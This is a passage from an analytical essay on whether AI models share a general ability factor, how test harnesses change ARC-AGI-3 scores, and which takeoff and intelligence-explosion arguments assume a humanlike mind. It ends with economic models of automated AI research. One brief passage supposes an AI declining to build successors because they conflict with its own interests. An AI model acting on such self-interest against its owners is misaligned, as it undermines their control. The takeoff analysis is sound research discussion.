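| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | factor analysis |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% | principal components |

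Epoch AI's lower share may reflect its more varied tests, which include video, computer use and a game about building factories. It also had to estimate missing scores from similar models, so its figure is less certain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

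Epoch AI uses this agreement to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have taken all the tests, so Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several. Models that do better on harder benchmarks get higher scores. GPT-4 scores about 126, Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7. The margins of error for the two newer models overlap almost completely, so the index can't reliably rank close rivals, though it clearly separates generations of models.

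Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. In a 2023 study, Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to studies that don't meet the method's preconditions, for example because their tests don't cover most of the relevant abilities. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, though. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the comprehension factor correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, so a general factor could account for some of what all three share.

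### Is the general factor getting weaker?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tries to remove the effect of newer models being better at everything. It fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyses only how far each model is above or below the line. This lowers the first component's share from 90% to 77%. The trend therefore explains part of the correlation, but models that are unusually good for their date on one test still tend to be unusually good on the others.

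The paper also found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. It concludes that developers had begun to specialise. But each period had only seven models, and average scores rose from 59% in the first period to 80% in the second. As models get close to full marks on a test, the remaining differences are increasingly due to chance, which would weaken the correlations even if nobody specialised.

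The paper then subtracts the first component from every score and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. It takes this as evidence that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without such trade-offs. Similarly, a student can't score above their own average in some subjects without scoring below it in others. With five tests that contribute equally, the expected average correlation is $-\tfrac{1}{4}$, almost exactly what the paper found.

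The pattern among the pairs is more informative. Competition mathematics goes with advanced science, and school arithmetic goes with coding.

### Why a common factor doesn't show a common mechanism

The first component is a summary of scores, and several quite different mechanisms could produce the same summary. Godfrey Thomson pointed this out in 1916 with what is now called the sampling model. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, independent elements, such as facts and habits, and each test draws on 700 of them at random. Any two tests will have about 490 elements in common. If every element counts equally, the correlation between the tests is

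$$\frac{490}{700} = 0.7$$

Three such tests would again give a first component that explains 80% of the variance, even though no single capacity lies behind it. Someone with a high score has more of the elements. A language model made up of a huge number of simple heuristics, as some researchers suspect, could have a strong general factor for this reason.

Abilities can also reinforce one another as they develop, as Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. A large vocabulary makes it easier to read difficult books, for example, and reading them teaches more words. In a very simple version of this idea, each of two abilities ends up at its own starting value plus half of the other's final value. Take four people who have every combination of high (10) and low (4) starting values:

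| Starting values | Final values |
|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20 and 20 |
| 10 and 4 | 16 and 12 |
| 4 and 10 | 12 and 16 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 |

The two abilities have a correlation of 0 at the start and 0.8 at the end. They are separate, but they produce a strong general factor because each helps the other grow. Something similar could happen while a network trains, if learning from computer code helps it reason about mathematics and vice versa.

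AI models' abilities also rise together for reasons that don't apply to people. Developers train models on much of the same internet text and try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Developers with more computing power can improve all of a model's abilities at once. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor and its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The general factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

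If several companies each built a system by connecting a separate program for every field to a switchboard, and the richest could afford the best program in every field, the systems' scores in different fields would correlate strongly. We would find a large general factor even though the programs in each system had only their owner's funding in common.

Epoch AI distinguishes two broad possibilities. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

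Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, borderline component of its data. Models that score high on this component are good at long tasks in which they have to act, but worse at vision and perhaps mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title includes "Claudiness". Anthropic had invested heavily in coding agents, which apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, though such data could also improve other abilities.

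A better test would be to train copies of one model on different subjects and see whether each copy also improves at abilities it was not trained on. Even a positive result would not show which algorithm the copies use, since they might be learning a general method of reasoning or many small skills that are useful in several subjects.

The general factor also can't rule out a common mechanism, because it only reflects differences between systems. If every model had the same reasoning algorithm and used it equally well, the algorithm would contribute nothing to the correlations, however important it was.

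### Where AI models are still weak

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) found large gaps in the abilities of AI models, although a strong general factor might suggest that there would be no surprising ones. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard classification of human mental abilities.

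| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

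GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A person with that profile would probably have a serious brain injury. The table also understates the unevenness, because a model can't get more than 10 points for an ability, however far it surpasses an educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for only these two models on the definition's website. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may have a different profile.

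Another sign of unevenness comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in the time a skilled person would need, of tasks that it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times out of five. Suppose a model's horizons are four hours and one hour. If its success depended only on how long a task takes a person, its success rate would drop abruptly at some length, and the two horizons would be almost equal. The wide gap means that something else also affects its success. Some one-hour tasks may be much harder for the model than others, or it may fail at random on tasks it can usually do. Repeated attempts at the same task would help tell these explanations apart, and only the first would mean that the model's abilities are uneven.

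The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puts models in unfamiliar games that they have to work out by playing, provides a more dramatic case. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, although GPT-5.5 Pro was close to the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar puzzle with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but did badly at these games.

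### One model, two scores

OpenAI said the test's harness was lowering the model's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI used a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%.

The newer GPT-6 Astra took the test with two harnesses in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

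The difference had little to do with how much the model reasoned at each step. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

The 62.7% and the 99.9% are both correct scores, for two systems that contain the same network. Similarly, a chess player might play better if they could stay at the board than if they had to leave the room after each move and rely on a note when they returned. We wouldn't conclude from this that their understanding of chess had improved.

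Which system we should score depends on what we want to know. The standard harness makes it easier to compare networks from different companies. The adapter score better shows what someone could achieve with Astra in practice, and it fits definitions of superintelligence that cover the whole system. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other leads to errors. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness, when the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

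A harness can also contribute too much to a system's score. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to every user but rules out harnesses that are designed for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. A harness with a ready-made solution for each game would get a perfect score, but its programmers would deserve the credit, just as the programmers of Block's conversation machine deserved the credit for its puns.

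These results make a gap in a model's profile harder to interpret. A low score may mean that the network lacks an ability, or that the harness prevents the network from using it. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, but it might score higher in a system that saves notes and looks them up later. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of tests that a system can pass by compensating for a missing ability, because they want to know whether it has the abilities people have. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* takes the opposite view and compares testing a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Under a performance-based definition, memory counts whether it is stored in the network or in a file of notes.

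Astra's success also doesn't mean that it played the way people do. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, with its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

### How one scale can fit models with a different profile from people

The general factor and the uneven profiles can both be real, because the factor describes how AI models differ from one another, while a profile compares a model with people.

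Suppose three generations of AI model and one person take a knowledge test and a puzzle test with no maximum score:

| | Knowledge | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | 10 |
| Second model | 60 | 20 |
| Third model | 80 | 30 |
| Person | 50 | 90 |

Among the models, the two tests have a correlation of 1, and the general factor accounts for all the variance. Each model scores higher than the one before it on both tests, so the models' order is the same however we weight the tests, but the person's place among them depends on the weights.

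The correlation doesn't reflect the models' weakness at puzzles because it depends only on how far each score is from the average for that test. If we added 50 points to every model's puzzle score, the correlation and the general factor would stay the same. An analysis that includes only models therefore can't reveal a weakness they all share. For example, GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, but both scored zero on storing memories.

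We can reasonably expect a colleague who is brilliant at mathematics to understand a simple new game, because these abilities tend to go together in people. The correlations among AI models don't justify the same inference about a machine, because they only compare models with one another. If one model is better at mathematics than the others, it will probably also be better at the game, but all of them could still be worse at it than a child.

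Definitions of superintelligence cover nearly every domain, so when a system qualifies depends largely on its weakest domains. In the example, suppose each new generation gains another 20 points in knowledge and 10 in puzzles. The fifth generation overtakes the person's average score, but the models don't beat the person at puzzles until the tenth. Real progress is less regular. For example, scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped from below 1% to 62.7% within a year. A weakness that has lasted several generations can disappear in the next.

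## Which takeoff arguments assume a scaled-up human mind?

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Many people expect it to be fast. Some of them argue from what a human mind could do, for example how much a scientist could get done if her brain ran a thousand times faster. These arguments may not apply to a machine that is brilliant at mathematics but can't remember what it did the day before. Other arguments depend only on what a system can achieve, not on how it works inside.

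A takeoff argument assumes a humanlike mind if the only good reason to believe one of its premises is that people think, learn or work together in a certain way. We can check for this by writing out each argument's premises.

### Machines that design better machines

Good went straight from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine to a prediction:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
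2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

If the first machine that surpasses people at design is the best that people can design, it can design something better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", meaning a takeoff in which AI systems improve AI systems.

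None of these steps requires a humanlike mind, and the first premise is stronger than it has to be. An earlier version of the argument, in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), requires only that a machine be "good enough" to design a better one. The machine might be unable to hold a conversation. Good thought that people were more imaginative, while machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation. But a machine could make up for a lack of imagination by testing a million unimaginative ideas. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have evolved faster ways of multiplying matrices, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, and have improved the circuits of chips in production.

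The argument doesn't show that each machine will be better than the last at designing machines, by enough to keep the process going. If a machine only designs a better chess computer, for example, the process stops. This gap doesn't depend on whether the machines think like people.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument more carefully. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

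1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise is conditional on there being no obstacles, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers also stipulated that intelligence in this argument means behaviour alone, which let him set aside Block's and Searle's objections. He reasoned that systems that produce superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

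One of his two arguments for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, so engineers will eventually be able to copy it in software. A system made this way would have a human mind. His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to match it. This second argument doesn't specify a method, so the premise doesn't depend on copying brains.

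The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain, isn't clearly extendible either, because making an already accurate simulation more accurate only gives us the same person again. People can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, though, or run it for longer. Emulation, the most humanlike kind of AI, therefore fits this premise worst. Chalmers thought it could still help indirectly, because researchers could speed up the simulated brains, modify them or study them.

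For the third premise, Chalmers needed his "proportionality thesis", that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence a hundredfold. If the gains start at 10% and halve each generation, the total improvement never gets much beyond 21%. Chalmers doubted that the gains would shrink like this, because small differences between people, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to lead to large differences in what they design. The thesis doesn't assume a humanlike mind, but this evidence for it comes entirely from people, so it is a weak guide to how a machine's designs would improve with its other abilities.

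### The same argument without "intelligence"

Some people deny that there is any single thing called intelligence, so Chalmers restated the argument without it. Let $G$ be some capacity that we can compare between systems, such as programming ability, and let $G'$ be the highest level of $G$ in any system that a given system could create. The capacity amplifies itself if we can create a system with more of it than we have, and if, for any two systems $a$ and $b$ in the chain that follows, with $a$ the better of the two,

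$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

Suppose our programming ability is 100 and the best programmer we can create has an ability of 110. It is 1.1 times as good as we are, so it can create a system at least 1.1 times as good as the best one we could create, with an ability of at least 121. That system can create one with an ability of at least 133, and so on.

An explosion in programming ability matters mainly if it brings other abilities with it. Chalmers therefore added a second capacity, $H$, which could be any ability we care about, such as skill at science or war. He assumed that $H$ reaches any given level once $G$ is high enough.

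It's easy to assume that a machine's abilities will be correlated in the way people's are, but the fact that good programmers tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning doesn't justify expecting the same of a machine. Chalmers called the strength of such correlations in artificial systems an open question. He also suggested a way around the problem: a machine that is bad at science may still be able to create another machine that is good at it. This is fairly plausible, since people have written Go programs that play far better than they do.

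Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. An AI+ might decline to create successors because it could see that they weren't in its interests. That worry applies to a system with interests of its own. A system without them would design successors whenever its owners asked, so the owners' motivation would matter instead.

### What is growing?

Bostrom's book describes takeoff with a simple formula, which the reading group's next guide, *Superintelligence 6*, gives as

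$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

The formula requires a numerical measure of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can at least rank systems from less to more intelligent. A ranking isn't enough to calculate a growth rate, which also depends on the unit. Suppose a system scores 100, 200, 400 and 800 in four successive years, while its developers put in the same effort each year. The yearly gain doubles every time, so according to the formula recalcitrance keeps halving. If we count doublings instead of points, the system gains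 one doubling a year and recalcitrance is constant, even though only the scale has changed.

Chalmers noticed the same problem in his own argument, which requires a measure that agrees well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. Those intuitions come mostly from comparing people with one another, and we can't use them to judge whether a machine that scores 800 is twice as intelligent as one that scores 400.

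So the formula requires a single quantity but not a humanlike mind. We could choose an easily measured quantity, such as the time a system takes to design a working chip. Chip design would be one of Chalmers's self-amplifying capacities, and we'd still have to show that other abilities come with it.

Another option is to drop the graph and measure the time between two results, for example between the first system that matches a typical person in nearly every domain and the first that beats everyone. This requires no unit, but uneven abilities affect it too. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because it won't qualify as AGI until its weakest abilities catch up. The remaining time to superintelligence could then be short even if progress never sped up.

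Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance don't require a humanlike mind either. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* says the main ones are hardware and content overhangs, meaning existing computing power or written material that a new system could suddenly put to use. The commenter objects that people had probably used up both already, and that each can happen only once. On this view, the case for a fast takeoff depends on a huge increase in optimisation power.

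### A person with more time

Bostrom expected electronic components to be far faster than neurons. Combined with brain emulation, this gives an argument that leans openly on human beings:

1. Engineers can simulate someone's brain accurately enough to reproduce how that person thinks *(needs a humanlike mind)*.
2. The simulation can run thousands of times faster than the original.
3. A person with thousands of times longer to think would achieve far more *(needs a humanlike mind)*.

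The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of such emulations, which he calls ems. He supposed that a typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a person, so a forty-year career would take it about two weeks. Because ems would be people, he could use ordinary economics and psychology to describe how they would work, organise themselves and spend their leisure. If the first advanced AI systems aren't emulations, most of this description loses its basis.

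The claim about speed alone is stronger, because any program gives the same results sooner on a faster computer. But if we don't assume the system is a scaled-up human mind, we can't convert its computing time into human achievements. We know roughly what a good engineer can do in forty years. A system that succeeds at most one-hour tasks but fails at most month-long ones would still fail at those longer tasks if it ran a thousand times faster.

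The same difficulty affects what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, an idea he traces to Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years if physics allowed it. The two-year figure comes from the record of human engineers. A different kind of designer might need two months or twenty years of running time for the same improvement.

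Even people wouldn't get the full benefit of extra speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered this in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to run their experiments on ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold. If a share $s$ of the work still takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

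$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{1000}}$$

which equals 50 when $s$ is about 2%. If a tenth of the work had to wait, research would go less than ten times as fast.

### How far is it from an average person to Einstein?

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts two pictures of intelligence. In everyday life we think of a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On his own line a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left, and the line continues a long way to the right. People often read this as an argument about takeoff:

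1. Minds have places on a single line.
2. On this line, the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to an ordinary person.
3. AI systems will move along the same line without slowing down when they reach people *(needs a humanlike mind)*.
4. Soon after an AI system matches an ordinary person, it will therefore surpass Einstein.

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky uses genetics to argue that people have similar minds. If a new mental ability needed ten separate genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly, so he concludes that complicated mental machinery must be nearly universal. He compares people to cars of the same make and model, with slightly different sizes and ornaments.

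This is good evidence that Einstein's brain had much the same design as anyone else's, but it doesn't show that his performance was close to theirs. An ordinary adult and a chimpanzee would both contribute nothing to general relativity, so they perform equally at that task, far below Einstein. But he had little advantage over other people at recognising faces or following a conversation.

Machines have also taken very different amounts of time to go from average to best human performance. A chess program, Mac Hack, was playing in amateur tournaments in 1967, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years later. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself, went from random moves to far beyond the best human players in three days. But the three days cover one training run, while the thirty years include the time researchers took to find better methods and build faster computers.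 Someone who predicts a short takeoff from the Go result assumes that the right method is already in use.

If AI systems have a different profile of abilities from ours, they don't move along Yudkowsky's line. That doesn't undermine the weaker claim that the human range isn't special, so there is no reason for progress to stop there. If anything, this claim is more plausible for machines that don't resemble us.

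### The brain as a yardstick

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report used the brain to forecast when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Take again the rough figure of $10^{15}$ operations per second for a brain. By the age of about thirty, or $10^9$ seconds, it has performed

$$10^{15} \times 10^9 = 10^{24}$$

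operations. Cotra used this as one estimate of how much computation such training might take. Another was the amount that all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, which she put at roughly $10^{41}$. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed a network about as powerful as the brain and extrapolated from how much data existing networks needed.

Her argument assumes that a machine is about as efficient as a brain, within a wide margin, but not that it reasons as people do. The efficiency assumption may not hold for a system with a different design. A pocket calculator multiplies with a tiny fraction of the operations a brain would use. By contrast, GPT-4 probably took more than $10^{24}$ operations to train and was still far less versatile than an educated adult.

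The forecast also matters for takeoff, because if developers find the right methods late, when they have much more computing power than one system needs, they can run a great many copies immediately. The more a machine's efficiency differs from the brain's, the less useful the brain is for predicting when that would happen.

### Advantages that come from being software

A fast takeoff could also come from the digital advantages that Genewein and colleagues list:

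- **Input and output speed.** Language models can already take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal processing speed.** A faster computer can carry out each step sooner, and a larger one can carry out more steps at once.
- **Memory.** Current systems have memorised large parts of the internet, and their working memory can be far larger than a person's.
- **Substrate independence.** A system can move to a faster or more economical computer, perhaps even while it is running.
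- **Lossless replication.** People can copy a system along with everything it has learned, keep backups, and start or stop copies as they need them.
- **Sharing of experience.** Besides pooling the adjustments that training makes, copies can store and replay one another's experience.

An argument from these advantages to a fast takeoff needs only one more premise, that a single copy can do something valuable, such as AI research. That premise is about performance, so the argument applies to any software that can do the work, however it works inside.

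A humanlike mind would benefit less from the six advantages. An emulated person could run fast and have a million copies, but each copy would still read one line at a time and keep only a few things in mind. Nobody knows how to combine what two copies have learned. Anyone who relies on all six is therefore assuming that the system differs from a human mind in some respects.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. If this continued for ten years, which they don't guarantee, developers could run ten billion copies of an AI system for each one they run now.

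How much the copies would achieve together is harder to say, because human groups are a poor guide. Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. MIRI's reply to Chollet attributes this to how little information people can exchange by talking. Copies of a network can exchange far more, but they also share every weakness. A thousand identical copies of KataGo would all miss the threat to the same ring of stones, whereas someone in a crowd of human players would probably notice it.

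Shared experience can also mislead. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to decide. Suppose a doctor skips a test because she can see that the patient is well, but records only that she skipped it. A system that learns from her records may conclude that the test is unnecessary for everyone.

### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Millions of copies would work independently or together, each perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

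The number of copies and their speed come from the advantages of software, and the comparison with Nobel Prize winners is about results, so neither requires a humanlike mind. The human assumption is in the word "country". A country's scientists have had different teachers, hold different opinions and compete to find each other's mistakes, so one may notice what another overlooks. Millions of copies of one model might contribute little more variety than a single scientist, although developers could train groups of copies differently, as Amodei suggests.

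The phrase also makes it easy to assume that each genius has a Nobel Prize winner's ordinary abilities, such as remembering last month's experiments. We don't usually mention these abilities because every scientist has them. But the geniuses are all copies of the same model, so if the model lacks one of these abilities, every genius does too.

Amodei expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is about a tenfold acceleration, much less than the number of copies might suggest. The limits he cited apply to any system, however it thinks: experiments take time, data can be scarce and institutions move slowly.

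### Is intelligence tied to its situation?

François Chollet attacked the whole idea in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky quotes and answers at length. Chollet's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is always specialised for a particular body, environment and set of problems.
2. Most human ability comes from culture and tools, and not from the brain itself.
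3. People with exceptional brains don't have exceptional power over the world.
4. A machine with a better brain would be limited in the same way *(needs a humanlike mind)*.
5. Better AI will therefore come from civilisation as a whole, at roughly the pace we are used to.

For the first premise Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems does better than chance on average across all possible problems. MIRI's reply is that we don't live in a world where all possible problems are equally common. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, a rule devised in the eighteenth century puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

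$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of heads as 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and as about 0.67 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A rule that always answers 0.73 is better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but Laplace's rule almost catches up within a few hundred tosses and also works for coins with other biases. A person is more general still, and soon sees the pattern in heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, while the estimate from Laplace's rule only approaches one third as the pattern continues. So generality can increase, and nothing in the comparison requires the more general predictor to resemble a person.

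Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also question whether humans are general. Even if people are specialists, Good's earlier argument still stands, because it requires only a machine that specialises in designing machines.

Yudkowsky answers the third premise by saying that the same reasoning, applied to chimpanzees, would have ruled out humans. Nobody could have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee that no human would ever walk on the Moon. Likewise, the life of the great mathematician John von Neumann shows what a brain of ordinary size and speed can do, but not what one a hundred times larger and a million times faster could do. Yudkowsky's answer seems right. Chollet's evidence on this point comes from people, so his objection depends on the human mind just as much as Hanson's forecast does.

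Yudkowsky's answer to the second premise is less convincing. He notes that human knowledge of Go took centuries to build up and that no one could have reinvented it alone, yet AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days. He sees no reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning. But the rules of Go fully specify the game, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. A system can't learn which drugs are safe by playing against itself, whatever its internal architecture.

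Part of Chollet's objection therefore needs no premise about minds. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he explains that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. The question is then whether thinking is the bottleneck now, which neither Bostrom nor Chollet measured. Bostrom called human brain power arguably the main factor limiting the development of civilisation, while Chollet's essay denied that brains had ever been a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

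Chollet has since argued that people are already close to the maximum possible intelligence, which he defines as efficiency at learning. If they were at 80% of the maximum, no system could be more than 25% better, and an explosion in this quantity would be impossible. He treats speed and memory as separate advantages, which people can mostly get from tools. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't help anyone consider them all at once, as a machine might have to do to predict the shape of a protein. Whoever is right, a performance-based definition also counts what a system achieves through speed and memory, so a system could qualify as superintelligent without exceeding Chollet's maximum.

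This is what each argument would lose if the system were built very differently from a human mind:

| Argument | What it would lose |
|---|---|
| Good: machines design better machines | nothing |
| Chalmers: AI, AI+ and AI++ | some evidence that gains stay proportional and that other abilities follow |
| Bostrom: optimisation power and recalcitrance | nothing, but it still needs a single quantity that grows |
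| Hanson: sped-up brain emulations | nearly everything except the speed |
| Yudkowsky: the short distance to Einstein | the expectation that genius soon follows average ability |
| Cotra: the brain as a yardstick | much of its precision |
| Genewein and colleagues: digital advantages | nothing |
| Amodei: a country of geniuses | the variety and ordinary abilities of human scientists |
| Chollet: intelligence is tied to its situation | everything except the bottlenecks |

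## How fast could takeoff be without a humanlike mind?

Takeoff arguments that don't depend on a humanlike mind are about what AI systems achieve, so they don't need the word "intelligence". Economists instead model research output, meaning how much AI research gets done and how much it improves AI software. Their models work the same way whether the researchers are people, copies of a language model or a collection of specialised programs.

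### When AI research speeds itself up

Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software. If $A$ doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a system with the same abilities. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and several later papers use a model of this general form, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones:

$$\text{growth rate of } A \;\propto\; \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

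$L$ is the amount of research effort, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because researchers get in each other's way or have the same ideas. The other exponent, $\beta$, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Once AI does all the research, better software also means more researchers, because the same computers can run more copies. If $L$ rises in proportion to $A$, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if the return to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$, is greater than 1.

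Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling of $A$ takes a year. If $\lambda$ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take 5.8 years. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and ten of them take 20 years.

The starting speed also matters. If a huge number of AI researchers cut the first doubling from a year to a month, ten doublings would take about six months in the case where $r$ is above 1 and 20 months in the case where it is below 1. So progress could be very fast for a while even with $r$ below 1. For this reason, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which builds on Eth and Davidson's work, also models the initial speed-up from automation and how far software is from its limits.

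The initial speed-up could be large. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suppose that AI systems match human experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They calculate that one leading company's computers could then do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

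### Estimates of the return to research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate $r$ in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty, according to Chan and colleagues. If $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

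These estimates depend heavily on two growth rates that nobody outside the companies can measure well. When growth is steady, $r$ is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates of both. The number of staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

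Suppose, then, that research effort triples every year. The published estimates of software progress would give very different values of $r$:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | initial training of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | initial training | 1.0 |
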